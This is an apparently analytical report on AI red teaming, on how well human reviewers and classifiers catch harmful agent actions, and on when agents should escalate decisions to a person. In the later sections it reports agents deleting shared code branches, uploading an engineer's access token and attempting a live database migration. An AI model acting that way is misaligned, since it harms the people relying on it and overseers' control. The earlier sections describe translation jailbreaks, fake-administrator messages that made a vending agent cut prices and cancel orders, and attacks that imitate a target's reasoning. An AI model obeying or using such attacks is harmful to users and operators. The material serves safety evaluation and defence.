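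Expertise matters for scoring answers as well as for devising attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models can reliably judge simple matters, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine and cybersecurity. In several operations the team had to ask specialists whether an answer was dangerous. An automated attacker that relies on a model's score in such a field may discard the most dangerous answers it finds.

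Other judgements depend on how an answer affects the person reading it. When the team tested how chatbots respond to users in distress, it worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to define which replies were risky. Bullwinkel and colleagues believe that only people can assess the full range of such interactions, though they don't test this belief.

The team's evidence on cultural knowledge is mixed. Microsoft had trained its Phi-3.5 models to refuse harmful requests using only English, but the refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The team left open whether this holds for languages with less written material, and argued that people from different cultures need to help define what counts as harm in each place.

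As the number of products grew, testing everything by hand became impractical, so Microsoft built PyRIT, a free toolkit that helped the team test more. It rewrites prompts in many forms, runs known attack strategies and scores the answers. It can also repeat an attack many times to estimate how often it works, because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time.

This is one company's account of its own work, and it doesn't give separate counts of the problems found by people and by PyRIT. Part of it is also out of date. Bullwinkel and colleagues list designing system-level attacks among the tasks that need human creativity, but the Mythos 5 agent in AISI's evaluation combined several techniques in one attack without anyone telling it to.

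Human teams can also have blind spots. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or related work. They found that subtler risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release, which they attribute partly to organisational resistance and inertia. The participants' average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had under a year's experience. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but a team with that profile might well overlook how a product treats an elderly customer.

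### Who writes the list

Gaikwad argues more generally that such blind spots arise because a benchmark's writers decide which harms, attacks and settings to include, and the standard benchmarks come mostly from English-speaking teams in a few countries. An automated attacker can search a benchmark's list more thoroughly without revealing that a harm is missing from it. Finding the missing harm usually takes someone who knows a setting in which it occurs. Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people a test covers and the people who use the system.

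Cryptography provides a precedent. For about two decades, academic researchers judged the security of a system mainly by its mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against bank cash machines and found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and the exploitation of human procedures. Other researchers then showed that attackers could recover a secret key by measuring how long a device takes to compute or how much power it draws, and could break a system by provoking hardware errors. According to Gaikwad, these ideas came from people trained in areas that the mathematicians had ruled out of scope, and none came from decades of improvement in automated codebreaking.

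Gaikwad finds the same pattern in medicine. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. The calibration was accurate for the people it covered, so calibrating more carefully on the same people wouldn't have revealed the problem.

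To test whether a similar gap exists in AI safety, Gaikwad took 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard English benchmark, and used a program to translate them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Gaikwad tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weights model from 2024, and used another model to label its answers as safe or unsafe. Gaikwad left out the 25 requests about copyright because the model couldn't write fluent Yoruba song lyrics, whether or not it was willing to. The other 75 requests produced no unsafe answers in English. In the five other languages, 35 of 375 answers (9.3%) were unsafe, with at least five in each language.

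The direction of this result is fairly convincing, but its size is uncertain. No native speaker checked the labels, and some answers may reflect poor translation. The 375 prompts are the same 75 requests repeated five times, so they provide less evidence than 375 separate requests would. The test also covers only one small, now old model.

The test also shows that a person may need to contribute little beyond realising that language matters. Once Gaikwad had chosen the five languages, programs did the translating, prompting and labelling in about two hours on a laptop. The same script could run through every language the translator supports.

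Translation only carries over harms that the English authors had thought of. People who live in a place can add others. Gaikwad cites UbuntuGuard, a benchmark based on queries from 155 experts in African countries. It found that English-centred benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages.

Developers can also extend their lists after release by learning from incidents. Gaikwad accepts that this helps, and points out that in 2023 researchers got past GPT-4's safety training 79% of the time by translating their requests, a far higher rate than in the new test. The two tests used different models, so the drop only suggests that learning from incidents helps. Gaikwad's main reservation is that incident databases rely mostly on English-language news. If people's complaints never reach that news, the harms they suffer may stay off the list, however quickly developers respond to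 the incidents they hear about.

### Whether a model can extend the list

The cryptography precedent may be a poor guide to current AI. The codebreaking programs of the 1990s could only search, whereas a language model has been trained on text about cash machine fraud, power measurements and much else. An automated attacker with a fixed scoring rule can't add to its own goals, but a developer can ask a model what the list leaves out. How useful the answer would be depends on what kind of novelty the developer needs.

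Programs can already find new techniques for reaching a known goal. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in the output of their automated search, but that December Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying that its trained attacker had used strategies absent from both its human red-teaming campaign and outside reports. OpenAI attributes part of this progress to better base models, which make better attackers. GPT-Red later learned to write text that imitates the target model's own reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. Wallace and colleagues describe this as an independent discovery. Human contestants had also found this technique, which had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified.

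These results weaken an older argument for human testers. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) argued in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* that methods built for scale depend on broad, predefined strategies and don't adapt to particular systems. GPT-Red does adapt to particular systems, and when Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine models, the attacks it found for one model often failed on the others. Zhang and colleagues' concern about local norms is harder to dismiss, since an automated attacker may adapt to a model without having any information about the community using it.

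Programs can also find new routes to a known harm. *X-AgentRed* reads the descriptions of an assistant's tools, identifies the harm each could do, and links 914 tools in a network with 29,367 connections. It then traces backwards from a harm to find chains of tools that could cause it. A program like this could find that the shop's order lookup and its email replies together reveal customers' addresses, provided someone had listed leaking personal data as a harm.

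There is much less evidence that models can identify a kind of harm that nobody had listed. Feffer and colleagues asked an AI research tool for ideas about how red-teaming instructions differ, and some of its output shaped an early draft of their list. They then revised every entry and checked it against sources. This suggests that a model can help people draft a list, but not that it can find what they had all missed.

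A test of Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, illustrates how people and programs currently divide this work. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of Vendy, a simulation to practise on and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red achieved all three on the real machine with a message that appeared to come from a trusted administrator. It found this method without help, but people had decided which three outcomes counted as harm.

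None of these studies gave a model an incomplete list and counted how many real harms it added. Gaikwad describes a result that would disprove the claim that automation can't close the gap. An automated attacker with an English-centred list would have to find harms specific to other cultures as often as testers from those cultures did. A fair test would use harms that came to light after the model was trained, so that the model couldn't remember them.

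The shop doesn't have to wait for that experiment. It can prompt a model for attacks missing from its threat model with almost no effort, and the output might well include the burglar. It can also ask a warehouse worker, who may know that parcels keep disappearing from one street, a fact no model would have unless someone supplied it. Whether an attack comes from the model or the worker, an automated attacker can then try thousands of versions of it overnight.

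## How often reviewers catch a harmful action, and what they add

Red teaming won't find every attack before release, so some harmful actions will reach a person as permission prompts. How much that person protects the system depends on what share of these actions they catch (the catch rate) and how many of the caught actions the automated safeguard had missed (the added catches). Studies usually report only the catch rate, but readers can calculate both from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made its action classifier the default in Claude Code.

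### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They answered permission prompts while working in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

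The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer many similar prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the command appeared, so some of the decline could reflect differences between testers with short and long sessions.

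Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other counts can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those (5.2%). If either the classifier or the testers could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

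The testers caught fewer of the commands the classifier missed than their overall catch rate of 13.6% would predict. At that rate, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall. The commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognise too, perhaps because people and the classifier rely on the same warning signs. But Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, one or two that looked unusually harmless could account for most of the classifier's 116 misses.

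### Why the overlap matters

Two catch rates give very little information about how well two checks work together. With the same totals of 143 refused by the testers and 937 blocked by the classifier, the testers could have caught anywhere from none to all of the classifier's 116 misses, so the combined catch rate could have been between 89% and 100%.

Suppose the online shop receives 20 fraudulent refund requests and its classifier stops 17. Priya, a support employee, would refuse 12 of the 20, but all 12 are obvious frauds that the classifier has already blocked, so her review wouldn't prevent any more fraud. Her colleague Tom would refuse only two, because he recognises that their photographs show kettles the shop has never sold. Both are among the three requests the classifier missed, so his review would cut the number of successful frauds from three to one, even though Priya's catch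 rate is six times his.

A shop that wants its reviewers to catch more of the fraud its classifier misses should therefore look for people who have information the classifier lacks. Asking Priya to concentrate harder would raise her catch rate, but it would help the shop only if she began to notice the kinds of fraud the classifier misses.

### What the experiment leaves out

Anthropic makes the classifier and published the experiment to justify a change to its own product. Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation of the classifier, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported at the time.

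The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. Developers with their own work at risk might read more carefully, although developers also approve nearly every prompt in ordinary use.

Reviewers in the experiment also lacked most of the knowledge that gives people an advantage. Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, so recognising them took only attention and technical skill. The experiment included no command that looks harmless to an outsider, such as one deleting an old folder that holds the only copy of last year's accounts. The 5.2% may therefore underestimate what a well-informed reviewer would add.

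Anthropic also doesn't report the testers' false-alarm rate. Someone who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones without any judgement.

Two smaller experiments measured both how often reviewers caught harmful actions and how often they raised false alarms. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each judge 12 actions proposed by an agent. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent proposes to send a file built from the raw invoices. Some volunteers saw only a short description of the action, while others saw the user's restriction, the exact action and an explanation of how earlier steps had led to it.

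In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse every action.

| Experiment | Harmful or unrequested actions | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
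|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest information | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |

People can therefore do much better than 13.6%. But both smaller experiments were short, and bad actions were so common that participants had good reason to be suspicious. The shop's reviewers would see about one fraud in 500 requests, so they would probably catch a smaller share.

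If the shop received 9,980 honest requests in a month, reviewers with these false-alarm rates would also refuse about 590 to 1,400 of them, while Anthropic's classifier would refuse about 40. Reviewers who rarely saw fraud would probably refuse fewer honest customers than the volunteers did, but they would probably also catch a smaller share of the fraud.

### Harm in real coding sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use of Claude Code in May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and had a model score how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared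 with 2.4% of those run with the classifier.

This comparison is more realistic than the experiment, but it's weak evidence that the classifier caused the difference, because users chose their own mode. If people working on live databases preferred to approve actions themselves, severe harm would be more common in their sessions even if both checks worked equally well. The figures are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. If those systems flagged more minor problems in sessions run with the classifier, the share with severe harm would fall even if severe harm were just as common.

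"Manual approval" is also an imprecise term. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, so some of the harmful actions in the manual sessions may have run without anyone reviewing them.

### Programmers checking an agent's code

Answering a permission prompt takes seconds. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers who saw only a short description took a median of 16 seconds. Someone reviewing finished code has more time and can run it.

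*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 programmers as they completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code for two tasks and code that visibly failed the automated checks for another two. Its code for the other two contained a silent defect, an error that the checks didn't detect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

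The silent defects were functional errors, which make a program give wrong results. Nobody had disguised them, as an attacker might. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A programmer could find the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The automated checks had passed all 71, so all 28 were added catches. That share is far higher than the 5.2% in Anthropic's experiment, probably because the checks were much weaker than Anthropic's classifier and the programmers had a full list of requirements to compare the code with.

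In 65 of the 71 failures, participants did more than the mandatory checks, so most failures didn't come from skipping the review. In 23 cases, they added only something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases, they tested a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. In five of those 35, the participant didn't realise what the evidence meant.

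Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed, so a manager couldn't find the bad approvals by asking reviewers how sure they were. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. But fixing a defect also takes time, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes per task would lead everyone to resolve the defect.

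Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants also improved from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second. Between rounds, they saw the results of their first three solutions, and one later said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but their checks were better targeted and they more often understood the results. Reviewers at work may not improve in this way, because they often don't find out what they missed.

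A visible failure may also make people more alert for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and across all tasks, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure.

Results varied greatly by defect. Participants resolved the refund error 75% of the time, but only 8% noticed that a scheduling program wrongly merged back-to-back classes. An average of 39% could therefore be misleading for security, because an attacker would try to write something more like the scheduling error.

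### Whether agents should replace human code review

In most software teams, a colleague reads each proposed change before it becomes part of the product. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that teams should stop requiring this for routine changes and let AI agents review them instead. Monperrus describes the main purposes of code review as finding defects, enforcing standards, sharing knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes, and believes that agents can now do all of these at lower cost.

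Monperrus considers it unworkable to have agents write code and people review it. Code written by an agent tends to look right and pass its tests, so reviewers approve it without much scrutiny. Agents also produce changes faster than people can read them, so the queue grows and reviewers hurry. Review takes up 10–15% of developers' working hours at large organisations, and authors often wait more than a day for comments. Monperrus concludes that review no longer justifies this time and delay, because agents leave fewer and fewer defects that only a person would catch.

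That conclusion depends on how many harmful actions people catch that automated safeguards miss, which Monperrus doesn't measure. Much of the evidence is about how well agents write and repair code. On SWE-bench, a test that uses real bug reports and requests from software projects, the share of tasks that AI systems solved rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But each task describes the problem to be fixed, so these scores don't measure how well the systems notice problems that nobody has described.

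Monperrus discusses the objections that an agent may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, and that an attacker can hide instructions in a proposed change to manipulate the agent reviewing it. Monperrus suggests using several independent agents, with specialised models for security, but accepts that there is no complete defence against hidden instructions. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be accountable. They would also handle changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. This last exception could cover a lot of work in a business like the shop, where many of the rules are unwritten.

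*Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, a direct reply from a software practitioner, agrees that agents can replace the person who reads a change line by line for defects, but disputes that this makes review unnecessary.

Studies of what people and AI reviewers find give stronger support for keeping people involved. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined changes to the files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project, including which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. They collected 1,912 valid concerns that human reviewers had raised about such changes, then had three AI agents review the same changes with access to the whole project. Each agent found between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns, and the three together found 6.9%, so using several agents, as Monperrus recommends, still missed most of them.

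Where the outcome was known, the changes' authors had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three agents missed, so these concerns weren't just matters of taste. Many required knowledge of the project, for example whether an instruction was complete or should exist at all. Yang and colleagues also looked at 139 AI-written changes that both a person and an AI tool had reviewed in practice. In 109 of them, the person raised at least one substantive concern that the AI had missed.

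This benchmark can't show that people are better reviewers overall, because it consists of concerns that people raised and leaves out the problems they overlooked. Only 38 of its 1,912 concerns were about security. In ordinary reviews, security made up a similar share of comments from people (1.6%) and AI tools (1.8%). People also can't catch problems in files they don't review, and about 72% of the changes Yang and colleagues examined had received no substantive review of the instruction file from anyone.

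The gap is smaller for ordinary code. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, turned 234 issues raised by human reviewers into automated tests. They gave each AI tool's comments to a coding agent and checked whether the revised code passed the tests. Four tools together led to fixes for 97 issues (41.5%). This benchmark also leaves out problems that people missed, but the researchers read a sample of 92 AI comments and judged 84% useful. People and AI tools often found different real problems, so using only one would miss some of them.

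Acceptance rates after review provide weaker evidence. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 proposed changes and found that teams accepted 45% of those reviewed only by AI and 68% of those reviewed only by people. This gap may be a poor measure of review quality, since people may choose to review changes they already expect to accept.

Human review also has benefits that defect counts don't measure. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed blog posts and online discussions by software practitioners. Many practitioners said careful review is how a team comes to understand its code and take responsibility for it, and some worried that people who stop reviewing will lose the skill. Practitioners disagreed about whether full automation would make code more or less secure.

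So far, practice has moved away from what Monperrus recommends. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample of public projects, the share of accepted agent-written changes that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for changes written by people. But for 40% of the agent-written changes, the only reviewer was the developer who had set the agent to work, so those reviews weren't independent.

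### When people and AI do better together

Research on many other tasks suggests that adding a person to an AI system often makes the results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 experiments and found that people working with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) below whichever of the two did better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in these experiments the combination beat people working alone by 0.46 standard deviations where they outperformed the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI was stronger.

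The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using 420 papers. On average, people did 0.53 standard deviations better with AI than without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people and AI together did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this finding is exploratory and may reflect other differences between the experiments. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work. Averages over such varied tasks support few direct conclusions about security, but they cast doubt on the assumption that a human reviewer can only help.

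If either the reviewer or the classifier can block an action, the two together will catch at least as many harmful actions as the better one does alone, but with more false alarms. They can catch fewer only if one can overrule the other's decision to block.

In Yan's experiment, a model screened the assistant's 18 actions for a second group of 44 people. It allowed eight and sent ten to the participant for review, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. Participants approved those seven 46.1% of the time. Software that blocked everything the model sent for review would have stopped all seven.

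If the software had blocked all ten actions, it would also have stopped three of the 11 that the user's tasks required, leaving 73% completed. With people making the final decision, the assistant completed 97%. The participants therefore made the assistant more useful and less strict. Some of the actions they approved were fairly harmless. Of the 44 participants, 37 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 13 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

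An organisation can measure the effect of its own reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends placing known bad items among the requests that reviewers see and recording how many they catch. To measure what reviewers add, the organisation needs to use items that the automated safeguard has already let through. The shop could take frauds that got past its classifier, change the names and photographs, check that the classifier still passes them, and mix them with honest requests so that it can also count false alarms. It would need to plant them over several months, because it could learn very little about a reviewer from a result such as one caught out of three.

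## Which decisions should go to a person

Reviewers get worse as approval requests pile up, so an organisation has to choose which actions need one. It can allow each kind of action, allow it and keep a way to undo it, forbid it, or ask a person. The shop's agent might be allowed to look up orders, and to edit delivery notes while the software saves the old version. It might be forbidden to export the customer list, and required to ask a person before it refunds an espresso machine after the return deadline.

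*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends human review for actions where human judgement materially affects how safe or useful the outcome is. To identify those actions, the shop needs to know whether it can undo a mistake, how much damage the mistake would do, and whether anyone has information the safeguard lacks.

### Sorting actions

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' actions into five classes by how reversible they are and suggest a default treatment for each. The last column gives examples for the shop.

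| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing has changed | Act | Look up an order |
| Restorable | The agent can put everything back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Edit an internal note |
| Compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or act within an agreed budget | Order a replacement kettle that the supplier will take back for a fee |
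| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Change an employee's access rights |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit authorisation | Email a customer's address to a stranger |

An action is restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An audit log may meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

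Undoing an action can also do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, someone else edited it afterwards, and the software then restored the saved copy, which erased the later work every time. A method that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file alone when they overlapped. Recovery also depends on details that aren't clear from an action's name. After closing a browser tab, the researchers could restore unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text from a richer editor was lost in all three. The shop should test its undo procedure before relying on it.

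The labels are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with AI assistance. Sufi later rated 148 of those tools, again with AI suggestions, and 75 of the new ratings matched the draft while 67 were stricter.

Better sorting of actions doesn't necessarily reduce the number of approval prompts. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs without attacks. Their full set of rules, which also tracks what the agent has read, would have triggered 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes. In 29 runs with a successful attack, the full rules would have required approval for the harmful action every time, compared with 18 times for the simple rule. All 11 extra cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

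The size of the loss should be considered separately from whether an action can be reversed. The shop can't recall a thank-you email, but the email does no harm. If an agent closes the checkout by mistake, the shop can reopen it but may have lost a day's sales. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that escalates an action if the agent's chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or it costs more than a set limit. The guide counts sending an email as irreversible, so under this rule the shop would have to approve every reply to a customer.

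In three incidents from Anthropic's internal log, agents deleted branches of code from a shared server, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted to migrate a live database. The branches are easy to restore if a colleague still has a copy. Nobody can undo the token's disclosure, but the engineer can cancel the token and get a new one. A failed migration might stop a whole service, so that decision is probably the best of the three to send to a person for approval.

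A prompt can achieve more if it goes to someone who has the missing fact. A question about a promised late refund, for example, should go to the manager rather than a support employee. The agent should first check sources that are easier to consult, such as a call log. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) mathematically analyses the choice between searching further and asking a person, for an agent that can't continue without an answer. Another search is worthwhile if it costs less than its chance of success multiplied by the combined cost of the person's answer and the expected wait, which a successful search would avoid. If submitting a question costs little, the agent does best to ask at once and keep searching while it waits.

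### A rule for asking

A short calculation can combine these considerations. It uses six quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the action is harmful |
| *L* | Loss if a harmful action goes ahead |
| *h* | Share of harmful actions the reviewer refuses (the catch rate) |
| *f* | Share of good actions the reviewer refuses (the false-alarm rate) |
| *r* | Cost of one review, including the delay |
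| *V* | Cost of refusing a good action |

If an automated safeguard checks the actions first, *p* and *h* should describe only the actions it lets through. The expected cost of each option is then:

- Allow: *pL*
- Forbid: (1 − *p*)*V*
- Ask: *r* + *p*(1 − *h*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fV*

The three parts of the cost of asking are the review itself, the harmful actions the reviewer misses and the good actions the reviewer refuses. Subtracting the harm that reviewed and unreviewed actions have in common shows that asking is cheaper than allowing when

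*p* × *L* × *h* > *r* + (1 − *p*)*fV*

The left side is the loss the reviewer can expect to prevent. The right side is the cost of review plus the expected cost of refusing good actions. If the shop can undo an action, *L* is only the cost of undoing it plus any damage that remains, which is often too little to justify a prompt.

Asking must also be cheaper than forbidding, which requires

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*V* > *r* + *p*(1 − *h*)*L*

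The left side is the value of the good actions the reviewer lets through, and the right side is the cost of review plus the harm the reviewer misses. An organisation should therefore forbid an action if it is rarely useful or reviewers rarely catch the harmful cases.

Asking a person is most likely to be worthwhile when allowing and forbidding the action have the same expected loss. Even then, it is worthwhile only if *pL*(*h* − *f*) is greater than *r*, where *p* is the probability that the action is harmful, *L* is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, *h* and *f* are the shares of harmful and good actions that the reviewer refuses, and *r* is the cost of the review. A reviewer who refuses good and harmful actions equally often has *h* = *f*, so their review is never worthwhile, however dangerous the action.

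### An illustrative example

The amounts and probabilities in this example are invented, but the catch rates come from Anthropic's testers, who achieved 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions. Ten are risky, each with a 1% chance of losing $10,000. The other ninety are routine, each with a 0.01% chance of losing $1,000. The expected loss is $1,000 from the risky actions and $9 from the routine ones.

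Suppose ten of a hundred actions are risky and each review costs $1. Reviewing all hundred costs $100 and prevents about $50 of expected loss if the reviewer catches 5% of the harmful ones. Reviewing only the ten risky actions costs $10 and prevents $170 if the reviewer catches 17%. Even a perfect reviewer would save only ten cents on each routine action, which is less than the review costs.

A catch rate of 5% for all hundred prompts is somewhat low, because the reviewer would be fresh at the start. Suppose the reviewer catches 17% in the first fifty prompts and 5% in the rest, and that the risky actions are spread evenly. Reviewing everything would prevent about $111 in losses, which is still less than reviewing only the ten would prevent.

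But reviewing the ten risky actions leaves $830 of expected loss, so forbidding them might be better. If the reviewer also refuses 5% of good actions, review is the cheapest option only when refusing a good action costs between about $89 and $323. The organisation should forbid these actions if the cost is lower and allow them without review if it is higher, because the reviewer's mistaken refusals would then cost more than the harm prevented. With reviewers as accurate as Hossain and colleagues' best-informed volunteers, the range would widen to about $30 to $532.

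### Where the rule comes from

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for a pattern recognition system that can decline to classify an item. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for declining, the system should decline whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with *c* = 0.2. The system answers yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no when it is below 20%, and declines in between. A shop could use two such thresholds to decide whether to pay, refuse or escalate a refund request, but it would need to adjust them because paying a fraudulent claim and refusing an honest customer are not equally harmful.

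In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons for a model to decline to make a prediction. The item may be ambiguous, for instance because the input lacks a fact needed to settle the answer, and more training data won't help. Or it may be unlike anything in the training data, sometimes because an attacker designed it to mislead the model. They also point out that systems which decline when their confidence is low depend heavily on how accurately they measure that confidence. This is a serious weakness in security, because an attack that a classifier confidently passes never reaches a person.

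Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for declining a case, regardless of how accurate the person who takes over is. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaces this penalty with the error the person is likely to make on that case. The paper gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at it, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. The paper also proves that the older approach is a special case of the new one, in which the person's expected loss is the same for every item. In the rule above, *h* and *f* describe the person's errors.

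*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the same reasoning to LookOut, a software assistant that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was high, LookOut opened the calendar, and in between, it asked the user. The thresholds could shift with circumstances. For example, an unwanted interruption is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else.

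Asking LookOut's users whether they wanted an appointment was reliable because they generally knew. A support employee often doesn't know whether a refund request is fraudulent, so a rule for security needs a catch rate.

### What the calculation leaves out

The rule treats each prompt separately, but each one can make the next less useful. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system that models a person's accuracy as rising while they warm up and then falling with each further case. The software learns to save the person for cases where they will help most. On several image-classification datasets, it outperformed methods that assume constant accuracy, but the people were simulated. The burden of a review varies too, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats it as depending on how many cases are already waiting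 for an expert.

Too many prompts may also lead users to turn them off. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules with practically the same effect. At some point, 62% of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

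The probability of harm is usually a guess. If the risky actions in the example had a 0.1% chance of harm instead of 1%, reviewing one would save $1.70, barely enough to cover the review's cost, instead of $17. Few organisations have enough incidents to tell these two probabilities apart.

Attackers can also change the probability. If the shop sends a reviewer only refunds above $200, a fraudster who discovers this will claim $199. The shop could counter this by also sending a random sample of smaller refunds, even though the rule wouldn't justify reviewing them individually.

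Finally, an expected loss of $100 could mean a 1% chance of losing $10,000 or a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million. The expected-loss rule treats these alike, but an organisation that couldn't survive losing $100 million should treat them differently.

### Approving a plan or a single action

An agent can ask for approval less often if a person approves a plan instead of each step. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and proposes changes, but normally can't edit the project until the user approves the plan. The user can accept the plan, edit it, or send the agent back to planning with feedback.

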